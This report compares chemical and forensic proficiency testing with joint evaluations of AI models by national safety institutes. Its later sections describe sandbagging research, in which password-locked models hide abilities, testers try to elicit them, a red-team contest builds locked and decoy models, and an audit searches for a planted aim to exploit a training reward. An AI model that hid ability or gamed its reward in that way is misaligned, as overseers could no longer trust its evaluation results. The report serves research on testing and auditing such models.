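Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and σ is the spread the organiser allows. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and a score beyond 3 means the laboratory should find out what went wrong. If a water sample has an assigned value of 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre and the allowed spread is 1.0, a laboratory that reports 12.5 has a z-score of 2.5 and gets a warning.

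These limits are based on the normal distribution. A laboratory with no bias, whose results scatter exactly as much as the organiser allows, will score beyond 2 about 4.6% of the time and beyond 3 about 0.3% of the time. If it measured twenty substances, it would have about a 61% chance of at least one warning, so a single warning is weak evidence of a problem. A single satisfactory score is also weak evidence that a laboratory has no problem, since one whose results scatter twice as much as they should will still score within 2 about 68% of the time.

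Whether a laboratory passes depends heavily on the choice of σ. The organiser can base it on experts' judgement of how accurate the results need to be, or on how well laboratories did in earlier rounds. The second method is easier to defend to participants, but if the whole field is poor, the limits will be generous and many laboratories will pass.

The z-score also ignores how sure the laboratory was of its answer. The En number takes this into account:

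En = (x − X) / √(U² + V²)

U is the expanded uncertainty of the laboratory's result, and V is that of the assigned value. An expanded uncertainty is a margin around a value, usually set so that it should contain the true value about 95% of the time. An En number between −1 and 1 is satisfactory, because the two values then differ by no more than their combined margins. In the invented example below, the assigned value is 10.0 ± 0.4 and the allowed spread is 1.0.

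| Laboratory | Reported result | z-score | En number |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12.5 ± 3.0 | 2.5 (warning) | 0.83 (satisfactory) |
| South | 11.2 ± 0.5 | 1.2 (satisfactory) | 1.87 (unsatisfactory) |

North was further from the right answer than South, but it had acknowledged that it might be off by 3 micrograms, while South had claimed more precision than it had. South's mistake matters to anyone who plans to rely on a result without repeating the test, because the stated margin is their only guide to how far off the result might be. The En number is easy to abuse, though. A laboratory that always reported a margin of ± 20 would be rated satisfactory with almost any answer, so the user should also check that the margin is small enough for the result to be useful. The formula works for any two measurements with stated uncertainties, including two AI testers' scores for the same model.

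### Where the right answer comes from

Both scores are only as reliable as the assigned value. The most direct way to set that value is to prepare a sample with known contents, as with the OPCW's spiked samples. This fails if the sample changes before participants open it, as happened in the OPCW's sixth test.

Preparing a sample from a natural material, such as polluted river mud, does not tell the organiser how much lead it contains, but the organiser can have expert laboratories measure it before the test. The participants have to accept that these laboratories are better than their own, which may be hard to establish if the best laboratories also want to take the test.

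The cheapest method is consensus, which means taking the median or a similar average of the participants' own results. It produces an answer even when most participants share a fault. Suppose fifteen of twenty laboratories use a method that recovers only 80% of the lead. The median will be about 20% too low, and the five laboratories with the right answer may get warnings. Organisers who have an independent reference value can guard against this by comparing the consensus with it, a check that ISO 13528 covers.

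A 2023 test of firearms examiners shows how hard it can be to settle on a right answer even when the organiser knows the truth. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that Collaborative Testing Services, a commercial provider, sent each examiner bullets from a known gun and four other bullets, and asked which of the four came from that gun. None of them did. One came from a different type of gun and was easy to rule out. The other three came from a similar gun, and examiners wrongly reported a match in 19.2% of their answers about these bullets. The error rate on the provider's earlier firearms tests had generally been 1% or less.

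Almost half of the answers for those three bullets were "inconclusive". The provider accepted this answer as correct, along with the true one, because of the results three laboratories got when they tried out the bullets beforehand. More than a third of the other answers were wrong.

Inconclusive answers were arguably acceptable, because a gun does not mark every bullet equally well. An expert who bought two sets of the test found bullets clear enough for a firm conclusion in only one. So an organiser may know which gun fired a bullet without knowing whether the marks are clear enough to show it. But Scurich and Albright point out that this also means the participants did not all take the same test, so their pooled answers reflect the quality of the bullets as well as the skill of the examiners.

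Some of the examiners who made errors had assumed that at least one bullet had to match. If every test contains something to find, participants learn to report a finding. Organisers can prevent this by including samples with nothing to find often enough that participants take the possibility seriously.

### What three passes prove

Luck plays a part in meeting the OPCW's standard of three A's, or two A's and a B. Imagine a weak laboratory that gets an A on 60% of its tests, a B on 30% and something worse on the remaining 10%. A strong laboratory gets an A on 90%, a B on 8% and something worse on 2%. If *a* is the chance of an A and *b* the chance of a B, and the tests are independent, the chance of meeting the standard on three tests is:

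a³ + 3a²b

The first term is the probability of three A's. The second is the probability of two A's and a B, which can come in any of three orders. The total is 0.216 + 0.324, or 0.54, for the weak laboratory and 0.729 + 0.194, or about 0.92, for the strong one.

The difference in skill between them is larger than it may appear. Grades roughly like these would result if each test had seven chemicals and the weak laboratory got each one right 93% of the time and the strong one 98.5%. The weak laboratory would then miss about one chemical in 14, and the strong one about one in 67. The weak laboratory still meets the standard more often than not.

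A pass is only modest evidence that a laboratory is strong. If half of all applicants are weak and half are strong, 63% of those that meet the standard on their first three tests will be strong, up from 50% of all applicants. A failure is more informative, because only 14% of those that fall short will be strong.

The weak laboratory can also keep trying, since each new test completes another set of three grades. After six tests, it has about an 85% chance of having met the standard at some point. In the long run, however, its latest three grades will meet the standard only 54% of the time, so it would spend almost half its time suspended. The OPCW's yearly tests are therefore at least as important as its entrance requirement.

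A longer record is much stronger evidence than a place on the list. If an outsider sees nine A's and a B in ten tests, the chance that the laboratory is strong rises from 50% to 91%. These figures are illustrative, since real laboratories learn from their mistakes and some tests are harder than others. But they suggest that a scheme should publish every grade, as the OPCW does, so that other states don't have to rely on the label "qualified" alone.

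A pass also shows ability only in the kind of work tested. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to President Obama from his council of science advisers, gives the example of DNA analysis. Success with a clean sample from one person does not show that an examiner can untangle a mixture from several people, which is much harder and often necessary with crime scene samples.

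A laboratory can pass any number of proficiency tests without showing that its method works. PCAST distinguishes between whether a method is valid in principle and whether an examiner applies it well, and proficiency tests concern the examiner. It warned that accreditation, codes of ethics and proficiency tests are no substitute for evidence about the method itself, since pseudosciences can have them too. If an association of astrologers tested its members on horoscopes and used their consensus as the assigned value, most of them could pass without any evidence that astrology works.

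### When laboratories know that it is a test

All of this assumes that laboratories treat test samples like any others, but many do not. The Forensic Science Regulator's *The Proficiency Test Handling* (2019), a British notice about lessons from past errors, describes a laboratory that tested blood for drugs. It ran a few standard screening tests once each in ordinary cases, but on proficiency samples it ran every test it had, some more than once. It also gave the proficiency measurements to its most experienced technician, because a junior one had once got a test wrong.

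The same laboratory averaged two measurements in ordinary cases but six in proficiency tests. If the errors are random and independent, the extra measurements reduce the scatter of the reported result by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. A laboratory whose ordinary results would get a z-score beyond 2 about once in 22 times would get one in proficiency tests about once in 1,900 times. Its score would therefore not reflect the precision of the ordinary work its clients pay for.

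To find out how common this is, researchers have sent laboratories the same material twice, once as a declared test and once in disguise. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, did this with up to 42 certified laboratories that measured lead in blood. When the laboratories knew they were being tested, 4.5% of their results were unacceptable, compared with 17.7% when the blood appeared to come from ordinary patients. In the first phase, 7 of 22 laboratories would have passed on the declared samples but failed on the disguised ones. Parsons and colleagues nevertheless thought most of the differences were too small to matter to patients.

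The US Environmental Protection Agency's pilot study of lead in dust and paint, *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001), was smaller but had a similar result. Clients of accredited laboratories hid prepared samples among their own. The laboratories had all recently passed a declared test on samples from the same batches, but this time 29 results, about 11%, fell outside that test's limits. Luck may explain part of the difference, because the declared test involved only about thirty results from these laboratories and a minority of the laboratories produced the later errors. Some of the most extreme results came from reporting mistakes, but clients would still have acted on them.

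PCAST therefore recommended that forensic laboratories move towards undeclared tests, with samples hidden among ordinary cases. American airport security already did something similar by sending luggage containing weapons through its own checkpoints. PCAST thought it too early to make such tests compulsory, since nobody had yet developed and evaluated the procedures, but it hoped large laboratories would use them widely within five years. Until then, it wanted juries to hear that declared tests probably overstate accuracy. It also wanted a disinterested third party to oversee the tests. It quoted the president of Collaborative Testing Services, the firm behind the later bullet test, as saying that "Easy tests are favored by the community."

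The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, had already begun blind testing. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff in a separate quality division make up a case with a false name, an address from an online map and a real police case number. They prepare the evidence and deliver it through the police property room. By 2018 the centre's target was for these cases to equal 5% of each section's completed work.

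Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the analysts completed 901 such cases, all satisfactorily, and recognized 51 as tests. The clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would hold one. One examiner correctly identified a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled that gun. The centre gives a gift card to anyone who spots a test and fines them a dollar for a false alarm. It uses their explanations to make the next cases more convincing.

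A perfect record is stronger evidence when it covers more cases. With no errors in 901 cases, the true error rate is probably below about 0.3%. Most of those cases were blood or drug samples, however. Only 25 were undeclared firearms cases, and a perfect record on 25 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. The standard for "satisfactory" was also lenient in firearms work. By June 2021, the centre's examiners had completed 51 undeclared firearms cases without an unsatisfactory result, even though they had answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer.

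Most of the unexpected results in Houston were caused by the people who set the tests. In one case an analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine when the quality division expected only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. The tests also exposed weaknesses outside the analysis. A supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box asking for a fingerprint check, so the centre added another person to look for it. A declared test would probably not have revealed this problem, because it arrives in its own packaging with its own instructions.

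Houston also sends some firearms cases to a second examiner who cannot see the first one's conclusion. The two initially disagreed in 8 of 40 such cases, though they always agreed after discussion. Many laboratories let the second examiner see the first conclusion. Scurich and Albright cite a European study in which the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. Agreement between two testers is therefore much better evidence if neither has seen the other's answer.

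Undeclared testing costs less than one might expect. In 2018 Houston spent about $29,000 on supplies for its blood tests and very little on supplies for the other tests, because the police gave it drugs and guns that were due for destruction. Staff time is the larger expense, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. It also needs the cooperation of whoever normally sends in the samples, because the test samples can't be passed off as routine ones without their help.

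The OPCW has less need to disguise its tests than the blood laboratories do. Samples from real inspections also arrive coded and are obviously important, so a designated laboratory will surely give them to its best people. Its performance on a declared test should therefore be a fair guide to its performance on real samples. A national AI tester that evaluates a new model every few weeks may be more like the blood laboratories, and may give far more time and attention to the one model it knows is a test.

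## Have national testers already tested the same AI model, and did they agree?

No national AI tester appears to have taken a graded proficiency test, but several have tested the same model side by side. The American, British and Singaporean institutes did so first, in October and November 2024, with Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They wanted results to discuss at the International Network's first meeting, in San Francisco. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, described the exercise as a pilot. The aim was to learn how to run a joint test, so the network accepted that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

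The institutes' results can be compared on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. Technical staff from the three institutes met every week during the pilot to coordinate the tests and discuss the results, so they were not blind to each other's work.

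### How Singapore gained six points

All three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each maths problem and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their scores at first differed by 6.5 percentage points (96.4% for the American team and 89.9% for the Singaporean team).

The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gaps to two settings. One was the limit on how much the model could write, which can cut off its reasoning before it reaches an answer. The other was how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text, since a right answer it misses counts as wrong. After the fixes, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

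| Tester | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Under the OPCW's rules, a laboratory can't correct its report after the deadline, so Singapore would have been graded on the 89.9. The close final agreement is therefore poor evidence of how often these testers would agree if they worked alone. It is better evidence that the final score is right, because the teams reached it by finding and repairing particular faults rather than by compromising on a number. Anyone with the logs could check that the repairs raised the score.

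### Did the British and American scores agree?

The British and American maths scores differ by 1.6 points, and whether that counts as agreement depends on what the ± means. The Network did not define it. The En number, which is satisfactory up to 1, needs 95% margins. If 0.6 and 0.5 are already margins of that kind, then:

En = 1.6 / √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.0

If they are standard errors, which are about half as wide, the organiser has to double them first:

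En = 1.6 / √(1.2² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.0

So the two institutes either clearly disagreed or were too close to the limit for the rounded figures to show which side they were on.

The institutes' published margins are almost certainly standard errors. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so a score of 94.8% has a standard error of √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319), or 0.6 points, and a score of 96.4% has one of 0.5 points. Both match the published margins. In the same month, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also used one standard error for the error bars in a joint report on another model. An organiser who was grading the testers would have to fix the convention in advance, because otherwise a participant with a bad grade would have good reason to dispute the grade.

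Singapore gave no margin of error, but the same formula implies a standard error of about 0.8 for its first score. Its En number against the American score would then be about 3.3 before the repairs and 0.1 after them. A graded test would have shown that there was a fault, but not what it was, without anyone reading a transcript.

Even an En number of 1.0 overstates how closely the British and American institutes agreed, because they used the same questions. Their standard errors mainly reflect chance in which questions the benchmark includes. A harder set would have lowered both scores, so this can't explain much of a difference between them. A stricter comparison would count only the questions that the model got right for one institute and wrong for the other.

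The scores imply about 69 wrong answers in the British run and 48 in the American one. Suppose the model got 40 of the same questions wrong in both runs. It would then have got 29 others wrong only in the British run and 8 only in the American one. The difference of 21 would have a margin of about 12 (2 × √37), making it 1.7 times the margin instead of 1.0. The overlap of 40 is hypothetical, but the institutes had each other's logs and could have counted the real one.

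If the remaining difference was real, the worked examples may have caused it. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples and ended 0.2 points apart, while the British team apparently chose different ones.

### A ten-point gap without a mistake

On SQuAD 2.0, the teams agreed on a broad strategy but each wrote their own prompts to see how much this would change the results. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team had it reason step by step, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them for this benchmark. The American F1 score, which combines how many of the right words a model finds with how few wrong ones it adds, was 9.4 points higher than the British score.

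The En number for that difference is about 9 if the margins are standard errors and about 19 if they are not, so the results disagree either way. Nobody had made a mistake, but the margins accounted only for chance and not for the choice of prompt, which affected the scores far more. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the British margin of 0.4.

A chemist who states an expanded uncertainty is supposed to include every important source of error, including the method. The AI testers' margins covered fewer sources of error. In their joint report on OpenAI's o1 model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that their error bars did not show how results might change with a different agent design, meaning the software and instructions through which a model uses tools. A foreign government that took "73.3 ± 0.4" at face value would be badly misled about what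 another competent tester might find. If its threshold were 80, it would reach one conclusion from the American result and the opposite one from the other two.

The Network suggested reporting a range of scores from different prompting strategies. The teams also discussed registering their methods before the test and agreeing on how to report negative results. Both would be useful for uplift findings, because a negative result can come from poor prompting as easily as from a model's lack of capability.

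### Exercises that divided the work

The Network's second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The United States did not take part in this exercise or in the third, in July 2025.

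That third exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out a task. It was the Network's largest so far, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of private information, and the UK led one on cyber attacks.

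The cyber strand is closer to weapons uplift. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. They tested two open models, labelled E and F, on two benchmarks of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench, in an implementation by CAISI, has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode has 79 easier ones.

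The three institutes first agreed on a standard set-up. An agent had ten attempts at each puzzle and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt. It could run system commands and Python programs. The institutes then divided up the variations on this set-up, changing the randomness of the model's output, the token limit, the instructions and the tools one at a time.

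Most of these changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E had hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but it was mostly repeating itself. When the testers took away the Python tool, the agents usually ran Python through the system commands instead. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of standard runs, Model E solved about 67% of the Intercode puzzles but only 10% of the Cybench puzzles.

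This design is good for finding which settings matter, but it reveals little about the testers. Seah and colleagues present their results by AI model, benchmark and setting, and their main statistical model has terms for these but not for the institute that ran the test. If they had included such a term, and each institute had run the same standard set-up, they could have estimated how much a score depends on the tester. That estimate would be very useful to a government deciding whether to recognize a foreign result.

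The small effects are also consistent with the pilot's large ones. The three institutes first agreed on a working set-up, then changed only one setting at a time. Testers who start from scratch can differ in many settings at once, and one of the differences may be a bug. Both models were also fairly weak at these tasks, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit might hold back a more capable model.

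The report also contains a mistake that would matter in a real finding. Its analysis shows that Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the least and most random output settings. But Seah and colleagues name Model F as the model that got worse in their list of lessons, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary. The participants did not publish the models' real names, so an outsider can't easily rerun the test to check.

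### Faults that every tester could share

Agents sometimes failed because of faults in the test. Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found signs of a fault in the agent's simulated computer in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, the agent had to download a file from a website that the simulated computer could not find, although a person with an ordinary browser could download it. Both models failed that puzzle on all ten attempts.

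In another puzzle, the instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The mistake made the puzzle harder but not impossible, because an agent could recover by listing the files in the folder, and a better agent probably would have.

An AI scan of the transcripts suggested that such problems were common. It flagged a lack of internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard puzzles (those the agents solved less than half the time), but in very few of the easy ones. So the set-up may have made some of the puzzles hard. But the scan can make mistakes, and stuck agents try more things, including downloads, so a puzzle's difficulty may also have led to some of the failed connections.

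Comparing testers' scores might not reveal these faults. Every tester who used the version with the wrong file name would give its agents the same bad instruction, so their scores would agree because they would all be too low by similar amounts. A consensus value in a chemistry test has the same weakness. Reading the transcripts is a better safeguard, and is how the participants found the wrong file name.

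### Success on some attempts and failure on others

Chance also limits how closely two testers can agree. On Intercode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 puzzles (49%) on some of its ten attempts but not on others, and the same was true of 45 puzzles (57%) for Model F. Two testers who gave Model F one attempt at each puzzle could therefore report different results for many of them, even if they used identical software and made no mistakes.

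By a rough calculation, luck alone could easily put two testers' total scores up to 12 percentage points apart if each tester runs every puzzle once. This assumes the worst case, in which the model has a 50% chance of solving each of the 45 uncertain puzzles. The number it solves in one run then has a standard deviation of √(45 × 0.25), or 3.4 puzzles, which is 4.2 percentage points. The difference between two testers' scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 6 points, and 12 points is two standard deviations. With ten attempts at each puzzle, the 12 points shrink to about 4.

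Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in their scores fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may be enough for this kind of test. Japan's institute ran GLM-5.3 only once on each task, which left its results more exposed to chance. A proficiency test for AI testers would have to set the number of attempts or allow wider margins for testers who make fewer, because otherwise it might fail a good tester over an unlucky run.

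### When human and AI graders disagree

Agents that defraud people or leak their data are harder to grade than agents that look for a hidden piece of text. In Singapore's strand, two more models, C and D, judged whether the agents had acted safely, and people then graded the same work. According to UK AISI, Model C disagreed with the human graders in about 23% of cases on average and Model D in about 28%. The rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for Model C and from 23% to 41% for Model D.

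Many disagreements between people and the AI graders were about what counts as harm. In one task, the AI graders treated a user's request to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one as innocent. In others, the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. People counted that as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while the AI graders sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished. The AI graders were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin.

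Disagreement on this scale could change a finding. Human graders judged that one of the agents behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average. If another grader disagreed with them in 23% of tasks, always by being more lenient, its figure would be about 69%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out in the total, but the grader would still be unreliable on any single task.

The human grades were also an imperfect standard. Graders disagreed about whether some actions were harmful, such as an agent sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some graders readily marked difficult cases "not applicable", while others forced themselves to choose between pass and fail. Part of the 23% therefore reflects unclear rules.

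Singapore left the AI grades off the human graders' sheets to avoid influencing them, as participants had asked after the previous exercise. The Houston laboratory takes the same precaution with some of its firearms cases. In most of this strand, the participants checked only one another's grading, because Singapore ran the main tests itself and sent out the results to be graded. Those tests had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. France and South Korea ran some variations of their own, partly with other models.

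### The American and British tests of biology

The joint work closest to weapons uplift took place in late 2024, when the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Both tests covered biology, cyber attacks and software development.

Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They were therefore independent when they collected the data, but less so before and afterwards. The companies also received the initial findings before releasing the models.

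UK AISI withheld its biology findings both times, so the public record doesn't show whether the two institutes agreed about biology. Neither institute gave a reason, but the British tests may have involved more sensitive questions than the American ones, which came from a public benchmark. The two governments may well have compared their results in private. A third government that has only the published reports can read US AISI's biology results but can't check them against UK AISI's.

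The American results also fell short of an uplift finding. US AISI used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology, such as correcting a laboratory protocol or interpreting a DNA sequence. The new Claude model did worse than human experts on three of the five kinds of question that the institute chose, about as well on one and slightly better on one. The institute did not test knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, it said that without laboratory studies of people using the model, it was still uncertain what the scores implied about real-world risk.

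A single tester's choice of scoring method changed one of the o1 results. On questions about cloning DNA, o1 did worse than experts when the institute scored its individual answers, but about as well as experts when the institute asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. A government with "expert level" as its threshold would therefore have had to say beforehand which score counted.

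Scores also depended on the format of the questions. When the institute removed the answer choices from some of the questions about DNA sequences, o1 and most of the other models did worse. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379 for the length of a piece of DNA. The institute marked these wrong, but a tester interested in whether the model got the procedure right might have given partial credit.

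Both institutes published cyber results, but they used different tasks. The Americans used Cybench, while the British used 47 challenges, most of which they had developed privately, and sorted them by difficulty. The table shows the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, with the best result among the comparison models in brackets.

| Model | US result, Cybench | UK result, tasks at the "technical non-expert" level |
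|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 32.5% (35%) | 90% (82%) |
| o1 | 45% (35%) | 79% (90%) |

If a government had asked whether each model was better at these tasks than the models already available, the American and British testers would have disagreed about both. The American testers would have said that o1 was better and Claude was not, and the British testers would have said the reverse.

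Most of the differences are small, so the disagreement is less serious than it looks. With 40 tasks, the gap between 32.5% and 35% is one task. The British set had 29 tasks at this level when the institute tested Claude, so the gap between 90% and 82% is about two. The American gap for o1 is larger, at four tasks, but a score near 40% on 40 tasks has a standard error of almost 8 points. The two sets also test different skills, and a model can be better at one than at the other. The results could have come from two excellent testers or from one excellent tester and one mediocre one. To tell which, both institutes would have had to run at least some of the same tasks.

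The two institutes also assessed Kimi K3 jointly in 2026, but that assessment was about cyber attacks. In biology, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* names both as government partners, which does not necessarily mean that they compare results.

The most informative recent comparison was an unplanned one, between CAISI's and Japan's tests of GLM-5.3. Their final scores were fairly close, given that CAISI allowed three attempts and Japan only one. Japan's first score was faulty because of a problem in the software around the model, the same sort of problem that caused Singapore's faulty score in 2024.

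### What the Network has written down

The Network has since concentrated on guidance. By early 2026 its members had agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They had not agreed on how much to publish about dangerous abilities or how strictly to standardise report formats.

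In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic grading. It recommends that they decide what to measure, choose a suitable benchmark and split the questions into three separate groups. A handful are for exploration, typically 70–80% are for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% are for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the last group while they are still adjusting the test, because the prompts may come to fit those questions and make the score too high.

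Much of the remaining advice would have helped in the earlier exercises. Evaluators should start with small runs, keep complete logs, record the exact version of the model and the code, and read transcripts of failures. If they use an AI grader, they should check a sample of its grades against human judgements.

Testers should also compare early results with the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate large differences. That would have caught Japan's faulty run, since Z.ai's score was far higher. But it also makes testers less independent. A tester who searches for bugs when a score looks too low, and stops when it matches the developer's, will tend to reproduce the developer's figure, including any mistake in it. The organiser of a proficiency test would therefore have to use a model or tasks with no published scores.

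The Network left out most of what an uplift finding depends on:

- human uplift studies, for which it refers readers to guidance from the research organisation RAND
- tests of a model's safeguards
- tests of agents, although it says much of its advice applies to them too
- assessments that need experts in the subject
- the design of new tests
- the interpretation of results

The document does not give testers an agreed way to draw a conclusion about weapons from a benchmark score. NIST's draft on measuring uplift may fill part of this gap, but it is an American document and not yet final.

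When UK AISI announced the release, it said the members would next work on best practice for testing agents, among other things. It did not announce a fourth joint exercise, and none appears to have taken place since. The Network ran the first three exercises to improve methods. It set no assigned values or pass marks and did not grade anyone. This probably made it easier for Singapore to publish its faulty score next to the corrected one. An institute that risked losing its standing might have been less willing to share its code and logs.

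The document also leaves open the question about margins of error from the pilot. It says evaluators should report their uncertainty, but they may use standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent of confidence intervals). If the British and American institutes repeated the 2024 test today, both could follow the Network's advice and still publish margins that are not directly comparable.

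## What could serve as a test sample with a known answer for AI testers?

The chemists who spike an OPCW sample know the right answer, but nobody knows the weapons uplift of a commercial AI model. Even the company that trained it has to find out what it can do by running much the same kinds of test as the national testers. Without a known answer, a round robin measures only how far the testers agree. If ten testers all report no uplift, they may all be right, or they may all have failed to bring out the model's full capabilities.

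An examiner could check testers' accuracy by giving them a model built to have a known ability, or something simpler, such as a transcript to grade. Each option covers only part of a tester's job.

### Locking an ability away

Researchers have done the most work on models that hide something. They train a copy of an existing model to answer correctly when its input contains a password and incorrectly when it doesn't. Suppose such a model scores 70% on a chemistry test with the password and 40% without it. The examiner sends testers the model but not the password. A tester who reports 40% has missed the hidden ability, while one who reports something near 70% has found a way to bring it out without the password.

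This tests elicitation, on which a finding of no uplift mainly depends. It reveals little about the rest of the work, such as choosing the threat or designing a human trial. The 70% is also only a test score, so the examiner would still not know how much the model helps a novice.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) used models with hidden abilities in *The Elicitation Game* to compare ways of drawing the abilities out. Prompting could do it, and so could fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. Steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, failed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) revisits that result and reports that a better form of steering did as well as fine-tuning on eleven locked models. ("Sandbagging" is the field's word for hiding ability.)

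*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two kinds of lock that hide a model's ability. The simple lock changes only the model's answers, while the sturdier one also changes the internal activity that produces them. The better steering method worked less well on the sturdier lock, so a tester might pass with one lock and fail with the other, although the hidden ability is the same.

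### Five models and one team

The closest thing so far to an OPCW test for AI evaluators is a contest between researchers from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people made five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were hiding ability, and on which tasks. The tasks included science questions, programming, hacking puzzles and noughts and crosses.

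Two models were hiding ability and three were blanks. The red team gave some of the models harmless oddities to mislead the blue team. The table shows how confident the blue team was that each model was hiding something, first without permission to train the models and then with it.

| Model | What the red team had made | Confidence without training | Confidence with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
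| Oak | Hid ability on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Blank that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Blank that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Blank, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

After 160 person-hours without training, the blue team was right only about Oak. It raised a false alarm on every blank, and one false alarm is enough to fail an OPCW test. It also wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

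Cedar fooled the team because it had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password but answered 8 without it. The weaker model answered 6. The team made the opposite mistake with Yew, which was the weaker model itself with extra layers that did nothing. They found Yew's mistakes suspicious because they expected a model of that size to do better.

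The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single worked example raised its scores so much that the team became almost certain Cedar was hiding ability. The team stopped suspecting Maple but lost confidence about Oak, so it ended with two right out of five. It had run out of time to try this training on hacking puzzles, the only tasks where Oak hid anything. When the researchers tried it after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time the team would probably have been right about Oak and Yew too.

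A simple way to grade such judgements is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a model that hides ability, 0 for a blank). Lower is better, and someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Overall, the blue team's score works out to 0.63 without training and 0.45 with it. These scores are a little harsh, because the contest required at least 90% confidence to win credit for a locked model, and Taylor and colleagues suspect the team exaggerated its confidence. Grading testers by Brier score would give them no reason to exaggerate.

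The contest can't show how the blue team compares with other testers, because no other team examined the same models. Five models are also too few to rule out luck. A tester who tossed a coin for each model would get at least four of the five right about 19% of the time, but would get at least nine out of ten right only about 1% of the time. The result also depended on how hard the red team tried. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team raised no false alarms, caught one of the two locked models and was moderately suspicious of the other.

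The results for Oak also show that the assigned value can be hard to define. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by only 13 points, but training on the worked example raised it by about 35. The training must have taught Oak something as well as undoing the lock. It even raised one blank's score on science questions by 10 points. A tester who reported the higher figure for Oak could fairly argue that an attacker could train the model too. The examiner would have to decide beforehand whether the right answer is the ability the model arrives with or the ability it could gain from a stated amount of training.

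### How much access helps

Other experiments have planted a habit instead of an ability. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), teams looked for a concealed aim, which was to exploit the system that scored the model in training. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They did much better than the blue team, but they did not face blanks designed to cause false alarms.

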